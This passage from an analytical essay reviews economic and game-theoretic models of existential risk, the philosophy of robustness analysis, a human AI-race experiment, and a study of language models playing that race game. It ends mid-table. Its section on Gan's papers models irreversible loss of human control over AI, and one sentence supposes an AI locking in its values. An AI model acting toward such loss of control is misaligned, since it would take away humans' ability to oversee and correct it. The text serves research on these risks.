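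### Richer societies buy more safety

So far nothing explains why technology should ever become safe. Thorstad's objection to the time of perils was that its defenders had not shown why risk would fall, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason. In the second part of their 2024 paper, technology always raises the hazard directly, but society can give up some consumption to lower it. With $x$ for the share of possible consumption that people enjoy,

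$$C = Ax, \qquad h = \bar h\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\ \beta > 1$$

The condition $\beta > \alpha$ means a society that holds consumption steady while technology improves becomes safer, because it can use all the extra capacity for protection.

A planner chooses $x$. Cutting consumption by 1% costs 1% of $C\,u'(C)$, the marginal utility of consumption times its amount. It also lowers the hazard by $\beta$%, which is worth $\beta$% of $h$ times $V$, the value of the future. The planner keeps cutting until the two are equal:

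$$h = \frac{C\,u'(C)}{\beta V}$$

The outcome depends on the risk aversion $\gamma$, which also determines whether utility has a ceiling in Jones's model. When $\gamma$ is above 1, $C\,u'(C)$ shrinks towards zero as people get richer while $V$ levels off, so the hazard falls exponentially and the cumulative hazard is finite. When $\gamma$ is 1, utility is logarithmic, $C\,u'(C)$ stays constant and $V$ grows only in proportion to time. The hazard then falls like $1/t$, so the cumulative hazard is infinite. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level. Survival therefore requires $\gamma$ to be above 1. The argument works for any positive discount rate, so the planner doesn't need to care about the distant future.

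Early on, consumption is scarce and the future is worth less, so the planner adopts every new technology, which raises the hazard. Later the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution.

Suppose $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 2, $\alpha$ is 1 and technology grows by 2% a year. Once the planner is spending on safety, consumption grows by 0.67% a year in the long run and the hazard falls at the same rate. If the hazard peaks at 0.1% a year, the cumulative hazard after that is 0.15 and the chance of survival is 86%. With the same peak but technology growth of 4% a year, the chance of survival is 93%. Faster expected growth also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety today.

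At 2% growth, paying for this safety lowers the share of possible consumption that people enjoy by 1.33% a year, so after a century of this spending they give up nearly three-quarters of it. A perfect planner might do that, but safety protects everyone whether or not they pay for it, so real countries have reason to let others pay. Growiec and Prettner note that poor coordination could prevent the fall in risk. They also point out that an advanced AI might make its values permanent before anyone realises that consumption is dangerous, and then nobody would pay for safety.

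Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that, at least in the model they chose, the planner's response widens the range of conditions under which acceleration also lowers transition risk.

### How the claim changed between versions

The 2019 model has a different hazard equation, in which risk depends on total consumption $C$ and the total output of safety goods, written here as $Z$:

$$h = \bar h\,C^{\varepsilon}Z^{-\beta}$$

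Population grows for ever, and people work or do research in either sector. If society always devotes the same share of its people to safety, the two sectors' outputs grow together and the hazard changes at $\varepsilon-\beta$ times the growth rate of the economy. The sign of that difference, which Aschenbrenner calls the scale effect, then determines whether society has any chance of surviving for ever. With 3% growth and a hazard that starts at 0.1% a year, that chance is 72% if the difference is −0.1 and zero if it is +0.1.

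If society can choose its spending, a moderately positive scale effect may produce the rise and fall in risk, but a large one can still make survival impossible. Suppose population grows by 1% a year and output per person by 2%. Even if consumption per person stays constant and all growth goes into safety, $C$ grows by 1% and $Z$ by 3%, so the hazard rises whenever $\varepsilon$ is more than three times $\beta$. The 2024 model has no population growth, and its assumption that $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$ rules out this kind of failure.

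| Version | What the hazard depends on | Claim about speed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Consumption and safety goods | In the time of perils, faster growth raises risk at first but improves long-run survival |
| Earlier 2024 working paper | Technology and consumption given up for safety | Acceleration typically lowers long-run risk |
| 7 December 2024 | The same, then speed itself | An acceleration of all technologies together lowers long-run risk, and the exceptions are typically extreme policy failures or danger from speed |
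| 23 December 2025 | State, policy and speed | The growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high |

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) already made the two central arguments, that faster progress means less time at each level and more willingness to pay for safety. The December 2024 version also called the supposed trade-off between progress and survival typically illusory. A year later, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) claimed that no trade-off exists below the growth rate that minimises risk. This claim is weaker but better, because it allows for the case where haste is dangerous. Unlike the earlier wording, it supports speeding up from where we are now only if the world is growing more slowly than the safest rate, which nobody has measured.

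Critics of the 2019 draft objected mainly to its hazard equation. They argued that the exponents may change as technology matures, so that safety measures that are weak now become strong later. Even a perfect measurement of today's values would then give the wrong forecast. Society could also switch to less dangerous goods without consuming less. The critics thought other equally reasonable assumptions could easily overturn the headline results, so the paper should change people's views only a little.

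They still considered some weaker conclusions robust: richer people have more reason to pay for survival, adjusting safety spending over time can matter a great deal, and a time of perils can follow from a simple model without many guesses about future inventions. They also argued that if growth is inevitable and either always raises risk or always lowers it, people who don't know which might as well speed it up, because humanity is doomed anyway if growth always raises risk. This argument depends on valuing only permanent survival, since acceleration would make a doomed civilisation end sooner. The critics themselves doubted that growth always affects risk in the same direction.

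### Protection that comes with time

In the basic model, slower progress delays protective technology as much as dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster progress can raise total risk if protection instead improves with calendar time. They let the hazard equal $A_t x_t$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology and $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$ represents policies and tools that improve over time. If $A_t = (1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If $A_t = (1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

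The earlier example of a dangerous 20-year period can show what determines whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk. Suppose safety work cuts the hazard by the same percentage every year, however fast technology advances.

| Yearly fall in hazard from safety work | Survival at normal speed | Survival at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 61% |
| 1% | 58% | 69% |
| 2.3% | 78% | 78% |
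| 4% | 91% | 86% |

Doubling the speed halves the time in danger but also starts the danger 25 years earlier, when people know less about how to handle it. With these illustrative numbers, the earlier start adds more risk than the shorter exposure removes if safety work cuts the hazard by more than about 2.3% a year. The claim that faster progress is safer therefore depends largely on assuming that protection arrives with technology rather than with time. That assumption is probably more realistic in some fields than in others. Vaccines need advanced biology, while a treaty needs years of negotiation and little new technology.

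Economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a different set-up to ask whether science is still worth its cost if it can also create dangers. Clancy accepts that Aschenbrenner's model can favour acceleration, because getting rich sooner means fewer years of risk. But he also uses the same family of models, in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology, to argue for giving safety more weight than faster growth. He thinks that if transformative AI could come soon, several years of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that developing protective technologies first may reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the speed of all research would. This is consistent with their main result, which concerns only an equal acceleration of every technology.

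### Slowing down AI when nobody knows how well safety research works

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes the split between state and transition risk from the version of *Existential Risk and Growth* dated 5 January 2026 and applies it to one AI company. Capability $F$ rises from 0, where an AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, with a hazard of

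$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the state risk of operating a system with capability $F$, and $k$ is the transition risk for each unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge $S$ reduces both in the same proportion, and it grows month by month as the company does safety research.

The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that half the hazard is state risk and that computing power doubles every six months.

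If safety research achieves nothing, $S$ stays at zero and the basic result returns. Cutting capability research from 50% of the company's computing power to 7.7% lengthens the 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous system. But a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the more dangerous levels faster. This benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, and it also depends on faster progress not making each advance riskier.

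When safety research does work, a month of delay has a second benefit. Ignoring the growth of computing power, the reduction in cumulative hazard per month of a short pause is

$$m\,R - w$$

where $m$ is the knowledge gained in a month, $R$ is the hazard still ahead and $w$ is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current system. At the start, with the productivity Gan fitted to the example, this is $0.086 \times 1.386 - 0.002$, or 0.117. It turns negative at month 15.9. About two-thirds of the total hazard still lies ahead then, but the current system has become so dangerous that a month of standing still adds more hazard than the new knowledge removes.

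Gan also tested when a single 12-month pause would do the most good, with the freed research computing power moved to safety. This test shows why testers should try assumptions in pairs.

| Changed assumption | Best month to start |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive by the end | 0 |
| Half of early safety knowledge stops applying to the final system | 2.1 |
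| Both | 9.2 |

With the second change alone, waiting gains only 0.03 percentage points over starting at once. With both changes, waiting until month 9.2 gains 3.1 points, because later research then produces more knowledge and less of it goes out of date.

The productivity of safety research also limits what a regulator can promise. Suppose the regulator caps the monthly hazard at 4.9% and allows at most a year of delay. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final system is 57 times the cap, so $S$ must reach $\ln 57$, or about 4.05. If all computing power goes to safety research and productivity is at its fitted value, $S$ grows by 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If productivity is below 57% of the fitted value, no plan can meet both limits. Gan describes a plan that works at 69% or above, but leaves open whether any plan works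 between 57% and 69%.

The companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each level but also lengthens exposure to state risk. At the fitted productivity, the effect of the added safety knowledge is 1.002 per unit of research share and the effect of the longer exposure is 0.183, so slowing down helps. Taking it from capability research then cuts the hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers.

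At a tenth of that productivity, the two effects are 0.555 and 0.900, and slowing down raises total risk. The net effect of slowing down changes sign at 16.3% of the fitted value. Below that point, safety research still reduces risk, but not by enough to make up for the longer exposure.

Even when slowing down is safer, another approach may reduce hazard with less loss of service to customers. Delay deprives customers of more service if they can use the computing power that capability research releases once development ends. When Gan assumes they can use all of it, taking computing power from customers reduces more hazard per unit of service lost than taking it from capability research. When they can use none of it, taking it from capability research reduces more.

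The 16.3% is a percentage of the fitted productivity, which nobody has measured, so the wide margin of safety it seems to give the view that slower is safer is uncertain. Gan chose the fitted value so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's guess about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan decided to treat that policy as a pause. The model therefore assumes that a year's delay would be very useful, and its support for slowing down depends on that assumption.

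## Judging how much agreement between models proves

A model fitted to one guess gives weak support for slowing AI down, so it is worth checking whether other models give the same answer. Sometimes they do, as with six race models in which fiercer rivalry adds danger, though three of them use the same payoffs as the first. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what such agreement proves, mostly using examples from biology and economics.

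### Levins's independent lies

In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins made the classic case for treating agreement between models as evidence. Physicists can use mechanics to calculate how much ignoring air resistance distorts an answer. Population biologists have no comparable theory, so they cannot tell from one model whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. A result that appears in all of them probably does not depend on any one simplification.

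In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and experiments (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, *Robustness analysis*, 2023). He thought people should trust what they can detect in several ways that are at least partly independent. He also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly assume this independence.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned Levins's idea into a procedure, using models of predators and prey. In the simplest of these, prey $V$ multiply at rate $r$ and predators $P$ die at rate $m$:

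$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

Here $a$ measures how easily predators catch prey, and $b$ is the number of new predators each catch produces. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the average populations, $r/a$ predators and $m/(ab)$ prey. A pesticide that harms both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$. If $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and $m$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the average number of predators falls by 20% and the average number of prey rises by 20%. This surprising effect is called the Volterra principle, after the mathematician Vito Volterra.

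Weisberg's procedure has four steps.

1. Find a common result. If prey can grow only up to a limit $K$, the average number of predators becomes $(r/a)(1-m/(abK))$, and a pesticide still shifts the balance towards prey. It also does so if predators can eat only so much. By contrast, the endless regular cycles of the simplest model disappear once prey growth has a limit.
2. Find the common structure that produces the result. In these models, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey.
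3. Join the two in a conditional statement about the world. Other things being equal, if real populations control each other in this way, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators.
4. Find the limits of the statement by changing the models further until the link between structure and result breaks.

The procedure also works for HANDY and its descendants. Their common result is that no steady state includes people, and their common structure is that people need more to maintain their numbers than one worker can extract from untouched Nature. The conditional statement is that, other things being equal, a society in this position will collapse. A larger stockpile only delays the collapse, but the statement fails if hungry people can extract more than the models allow.

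A conditional statement can be true even if no real society meets its condition. Weisberg therefore asks for separate reasons to believe that the common structure is present and that nothing else interferes.

### Agreement among models that are all false

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's argument in 1993. According to Weisberg, they reasoned that a modeller may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all are false, or not know either way. Agreement guarantees a true result only if at least one model is true. But Levins wanted the method for cases where every model is an idealisation, and so strictly false.

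The survival formula, for example, gives infinitely many models with a constant hazard above zero, one for each value of the hazard, and they all imply that catastrophe is certain in the long run. If the real hazard halves every century, all of these models are false and catastrophe is not certain.

Orzack and Sober also asked what "independent" could mean. Competing models of the same thing are not logically independent, because if one is true the others must be false. They also usually share much of their content, so they are not like separate witnesses, and their agreement may reflect what they share rather than the world. For example, the original HANDY runs and the later runs with random shocks both showed an egalitarian society collapsing permanently. In both, a time step could reduce Nature to zero, which the equations do not allow.

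Levins replied that he had never meant to do without observation, since modellers use it to choose the core of a model and later to test predictions. Weisberg adds that scientists already have evidence, which he calls low-level confirmation, that certain kinds of mathematics can represent certain kinds of systems. A biologist who has watched a population follow a logistic curve for 20 generations can reasonably use that curve for the next few. On Weisberg's account, a robust theorem gets its support from such experience, and comparing models only helps to find the theorem.

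This reply depends heavily on how credible the family of models was to begin with. Houkes and Vaesen argue in *Robust!* that comparing models within a family cannot make the family itself more credible. They discuss simulations in which new technologies compete under equations much like those for predators and prey. Over a range of parameter values, when competition was intense, technologies disappeared at least as fast as new ones arrived. But someone who sees phones quickly disappear from the market cannot infer that competition is the cause, because other models, which the simulations never included, explain the spread of technologies by imitation between consumers.

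Low-level confirmation is scarce for existential risk. Ecologists have long used differential equations to model animal populations, but nobody has comparable experience using them to model the loss of human control over AI.

### Discovery or confirmation

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, conclude that comparing models can suggest causal claims worth testing but can't confirm them. Their reason for believing the Volterra principle would be an experiment in which someone applied a pesticide to a real predator-prey system and saw the predicted effect. After that experiment, agreement between the models would add nothing.

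Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argue that some false assumptions always remain, because modellers replace only a few at a time. For instance, the ecologist Henry Horn checked what happens in a model of forest change if dead trees are not replaced at once, but he left other false assumptions untouched. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also argue that models are rarely independent. Modellers in one field use the same mathematical tools, and they may choose assumptions because these preserve an interesting result.

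Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend a more modest role for agreement between models. They separate a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causal mechanism, from its tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics solvable. If a result still holds when modellers replace a tractability assumption, it does not depend on that assumption. This is a good reason to be more confident that the mechanism produces the result, even without new data.

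Kuorikoski and colleagues use the example of a model of why firms cluster in the same places. It predicts clustering when large-scale production is cheap, firms have market power and transport costs are low. Some versions assume that transport costs rise in a straight line with distance, and others that part of the goods "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but both reflect the fact that transporting goods further costs more. Kuorikoski and colleagues call the two falsehoods independent if there is no prior reason to think they distort the result in the same way. The model predicts clustering under either assumption, so the result depends on how high transport costs are, not on their exact form.

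They also answer the complaint that some false assumptions always remain. Every model contains idealisations, so a standard that forbids them can't separate good models from bad ones. As for biased choices, they think scientists have a strong incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile. That incentive is probably weaker in the study of existential risk, where only a few people may have modelled a given question.

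Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that robustness analysis is sensible only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic, and that no amount of it helps a field that never questions its core assumptions. They are therefore close to their critics on most toy models of existential risk, because the substantial assumptions of these models are often the ones in doubt.

### Harris on independence

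In 2010 Kuorikoski and colleagues proposed a stricter test of independence. Two extra assumptions pass if learning that a result follows from the model's core with one of them does not change how likely one thinks it is that the result follows from the core with the other. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, reports that the philosopher Margherita Harris rejected this test in 2021. Both derivations contain the core, so success with one extra assumption makes success with the other more likely. For example, an economist who finds clustering with straight-line transport costs will expect to find it with iceberg costs too. According to Lehtinen, Harris also denied that robustness is always enough to justify extending a claim from the models to the real world.

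Lehtinen accepts Harris's reasoning about the test but thinks it helps the defenders. The economist's expectation rises only because the first derivation gave some reason to think that the core produces the result, and that is the kind of learning the defenders wanted to justify. Harris's objection rules out counting models as independent evidence, but not the narrower claim that successfully replacing an assumption removes the suspicion that the result depends on it.

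### Ruling out a rival explanation

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018 to judge a new model by which explanations of earlier models' agreement it can rule out. When several models agree, their common core may produce the result, or some simplification may. A new model is a useful test if we would expect the same result again under the first explanation but a different one under the second.

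In the simplest predator-prey model, prey cannot hide, and someone might suspect that this produces the Volterra principle. A model in which prey can take cover tests that suspicion, and the principle still holds. A hundred more runs in which prey cannot hide would give no reason to drop the suspicion.

Schupbach's proof assumes that, if the core explanation is right, the new model will almost certainly reproduce the result. Lehtinen objects that people could be that sure in advance only if they already thought the changed assumption was harmless, and then they would learn almost nothing. On Lehtinen's view, confidence in the link between core and result rises most when the new model drops an assumption that modellers seriously believed might be necessary. Each further success usually adds less, and repeating an old derivation adds nothing. Harris's *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) examines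 other limits of Schupbach's approach when the evidence comes from models.

McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a more basic difficulty in 2025. They argue that when a proof shows that certain assumptions imply a result, it establishes a mathematical truth. A perfect reasoner would already know that truth, so learning it could not change that reasoner's beliefs about anything. Lehtinen answers that real modellers do not know everything their assumptions imply. This is plainly right. In work on dependence on AI, for example, Wu and colleagues reported an exchange of stability that their own equations cannot produce.

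Even on Lehtinen's account, a new derivation by itself raises confidence only in the conditional statement. Support from data has to come through some other part of the model. Climate models, for example, reproduce past temperatures and forecast future ones. If both results persist across models that treat clouds and ice differently, that is a reason to think both depend on the same core, the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Records of past temperatures then support the forecasts. Few models of extinction have a result that can be checked against observations and so support their other conclusions in this way.

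### Five models with one assumption in common

Growiec and Prettner's cautious conclusion about AI held for several time paths of extinction risk, but every calculation behind it used the same very high value of life. With Jones's lower value, the conclusion is much less cautious.

A simple calculation gives a general idea of what agreement is worth in such cases. Suppose that five models give the same result $R$ and share an assumption $A$, which we think is 50% likely to be true. If $A$ is true, the result is 95% likely. The remaining 5% allows for errors elsewhere in the models. If $A$ is false, the models tell us nothing, and the result keeps the 30% probability it had before anyone built them. Then

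$$P(R) = P(R \mid A)\,P(A) + P(R \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A) = 0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

Treating the models as independent pieces of evidence would give a much higher figure. If each model were twice as likely to give the result when it is true as when it is false, five agreeing models would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability from 30% to 93%.

The table shows how further information would change the 62.5%. In the last two rows, a sixth model replaces $A$ with a rival assumption that we think is 25% likely to be true. That leaves a 25% chance that neither assumption is true, in which case the probability stays at 30%.

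| Further information | Probability of the result |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| A sixth model that also uses $A$ agrees, raising 95% to 96% | 63% |
| Any number of further models that use $A$ agree | At most 65% |
| Evidence raises confidence in $A$ to 70% | 75.5% |
| Evidence lowers confidence in $A$ to 20% | 43% |
| A model with the rival assumption agrees, making the result 95% likely if that assumption is true | 79% |
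| A model with the rival assumption disagrees, making the result 5% likely if that assumption is true | 56% |

Adding more models that use $A$ cannot raise the total above 65%, because agreement among them is no evidence for $A$. Agreement from the model with the rival assumption is stronger evidence, partly because someone with these beliefs would have given that model only a 28% chance of agreeing.

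The total also depends on how probable we would think the result was without the models. If that probability were 60% instead of 30%, the same five models would give a total of 77.5%. Reporting only the 95% would hide both this starting probability and the doubt about $A$.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

The formula for $P(R)$ has the same form as one that *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies to scientific estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. There, a catastrophe takes the place of $R$, and $A$ means that the whole argument behind the estimate is sound.

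Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

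Ord and colleagues offer some evidence that flaws are at least this common. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 articles in a large medical database, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on it.

The possibility that an argument is flawed moves our estimate towards what we would believe if the argument failed. This almost always raises a tiny probability estimate, but it lowers the five models' estimate from 95% towards 30%.

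Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail between its theory, its model and its calculations. If $T$, $M$ and $C$ mean that these are adequate, the chance that the argument is sound is

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Someone who is 90% confident in the theory behind a toy model, 60% confident in the model if the theory is adequate, and 95% confident in the calculations should be 51% confident in the argument. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question, so the same model can be adequate for predicting the direction of an effect but not when it will occur.

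Separating faults in the calculation from faults in the model helps to predict which flaws a new model could expose. HANDY's permanent egalitarian collapse came from a calculation error that shorter time steps would have exposed. In the simulations of humanity's next 1,000 years, the model itself was at fault because civilisation always recovered in it, so better calculation would not help.

A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the chance that an unnoticed flaw undermines the conclusion. Suppose two arguments each put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if every available argument is flawed. With only one argument, the total chance of catastrophe is about one in a million. With both, if their flaws are independent, they fail together only one time in a million, and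 the total drops to about two in a billion. But if half of each argument's chance of failure comes from a theory that both use, they fail together about one time in 2,000, and the total is still about one in two million.

### Questions to ask about a further model

1. Which assumptions do the existing models share, and does the new one replace any of them? New parameter values leave the equations as they were. A switch from equations for whole populations to a simulation of individuals replaces many mathematical conveniences at once, but may keep the same causal story.
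2. Did anyone have a good reason to suspect the assumption that the new model replaces? If everyone already thought it harmless, its removal adds little.
3. Could the new model have disagreed? Houkes and colleagues point out that modellers sometimes use a known result to decide whether a new model is acceptable. When Weisberg and his fellow philosopher Kenneth Reisman simulated individual predators and prey, for example, a version without the Volterra principle gave way to a more sophisticated one that had it. Agreement obtained in this way is not further evidence for the principle.
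4. If the new model disagrees, can anyone say why? Houkes and colleagues describe a simulation of scientists exchanging arguments that failed to reproduce earlier findings about scientific communities. Its builders then identified the assumptions responsible, which showed more precisely where the earlier findings apply.
5. Did different people build the model, with their own software? Independent programming can expose a mistake in the calculations, but it does nothing about an assumption that both groups accept.
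6. Would it be better to gather evidence about the shared assumption? In the example of the five models, each extra percentage point of confidence in $A$ adds 0.65 points to the probability of the result. The sixth model with the same assumption adds 0.5.

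## Comparing the model with evidence and reporting the result

Evidence for an assumption that several models share has to come from outside those models. To turn a model's result into a claim about the world, a modeller also needs information from outside the model to say which real quantity each parameter stands for, show which side of any threshold the world is on, and give evidence that the mechanism operates.

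In the short race modelled by Han and colleagues, unsafe development spreads against every team's interest when $p$ lies between $1-1/q$ and $1-1/(3q)$. Here $p$ is the probability that an unsafe winner loses everything in a disaster, and $q$ is an unsafe team's speed relative to a safe team's. Companies could estimate $q$ by comparing how long a release takes with and without full safety testing, but they have no similar record from which to estimate $p$.

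Telling which side of a threshold a risk is on doesn't always require exact values. If $q$ is somewhere between 1.1 and 2, the lower threshold is between 9% and 50% and the upper one between 70% and 83%. A risk of 60% is between the two thresholds for every possible $q$. A risk of 30% is between them if $q$ is 1.1 but below both if $q$ is 2, so placing it requires measuring speed more precisely. Even exact values of $p$ and $q$ would not show that companies copy whichever rival has done best, as the teams in the model do.

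### Leaving model-land

In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith call the world in which a model's assumptions are true by definition "model-land". They describe two ways to get from model-land to conclusions about the real world. One is to test the model's predictions repeatedly against new observations, as weather forecasters do. The other is to use expert judgement about where the model and the world differ, which is needed when outcomes are too distant or too rare for such tests.

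Nobody can repeatedly test predictions of human extinction, so a complete model of it depends on judgement, though parts of the model may not. For instance, researchers can observe many times whether people cut corners when a rival does.

In *Chameleons* (2014), the economist Paul Pfleiderer calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have little connection with the real world but people apply its conclusions to the real world anyway. When critics question the assumptions, the model's defenders reply that it is only a model. Pfleiderer recommends checking the assumptions against what we already know before taking the conclusions seriously.

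A modeller can fairly say that a result is only an illustration, but must then give up any advice that depends on it being more than that. HANDY is open to criticism on this point because its builders offered a thought experiment as a practical way to detect collapse early. The same criticism applies to the model of Park and colleagues, who call their threshold a hypothesis but also place GPT-4 just above it.

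### People in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) reports a test of how people behave in a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 1 point for Safe and 2.4 for Unsafe. If the rival chose Unsafe, these fell to 0.6 and 2. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, which the two shared if they tied.

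A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance: that players would choose Unsafe less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would predict their decisions. The data supported neither. The frequency of Unsafe choices differed between the two caps by about 3% of a standard deviation.

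In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can win by choosing Unsafe just once. That earns an average of 103 points under the 60% cap and 99 under the 90% cap, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. The caps matter much more to someone who plays Unsafe in every round, who earns 49 points under the 60% cap and 12 under the 90% cap. A player who wanted only a small lead therefore had almost the same reason to take it under either cap, so the first failure does not show that people ignore danger.

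People chose Unsafe more often under the 10% cap than under the other two. (One caption in the paper gives the reverse result, but it is inconsistent with the regressions and the discussion.) Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap months later, after seeing how the first players behaved. The comparison is weaker than one between groups recruited together, because other things may have differed between the two waves.

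The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The table shows how a lead relates to the next choice, using sums of coefficients from the fullest regression.

| Last round | Odds of choosing Unsafe, for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | 23% higher |

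Players who were behind were therefore more inclined to choose Unsafe only if they had just played Safe. Even the result in the first row depends on how the regression is set up. Its p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if position made no difference, is 0.048, but it rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out each player's first choice and to 0.064 in a model that gives each pair its own baseline. The word "drives" in the title also implies causation, although the paper warns that these are associations.

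The link with the rival's last move is stronger. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. With a separate baseline for each pair, the ratio falls to 1.3 (p = 0.057), so part of the link may come from pairs that were reckless throughout.

A player who is sure to lose earns 1.4 points more per round from Unsafe and cannot suffer the setback, so even a calm player would choose Unsafe. This is a simpler explanation for the effect of position than fear of falling behind, which is how Fernández Domingos and Han interpret it.

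The experiment tests how people respond to a rival's moves and progress under one set of payoffs. It cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an existential catastrophe would hurt everyone. Players could always see each other's progress, so the experiment did not test what happens when rivals hide it. Individuals playing for points online may also decide differently from a company's board.

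### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the two-player game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

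GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but it plays differently from people. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, but 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them. The best predictor of a player's next choice was the rival's last move for people, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the cap on risk for two of the Gemini models.

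Changing the prompt's wording could also reverse the effect of position. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as having a strong appetite for risk, the figures became 63% and 50%.

A model can choose plausible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues audited a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. This model is not one of the seven in the table, so its results don't show whether those seven understand the game. The study tests how certain models respond to certain prompts, and gives no reason to use those models as stand-ins for the people who run AI companies.

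The human experiment helps to judge the theory. Pham and colleagues reconstructed its accompanying evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread by imitation. At its main settings, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% under the three caps. People showed no such drop between the 60% and 90% caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had found settings with more random behaviour that reproduced the human pattern, but they chose those settings to fit the data, so testing the adjusted model would require a new experiment with the settings fixed beforehand.

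### Whether a model can bear on extinction at all

Neither study contained an outcome that represented human extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need to be relevant to one argument that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether that conclusion is true.

They list an argument's premises and ask what any model must contain to test each one. Suppose someone argues that a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon cannot test that argument, even if it is accurate in other ways, but a very rough model with a moving Moon might.

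| Premise about AI | What a model must include |
|---|---|
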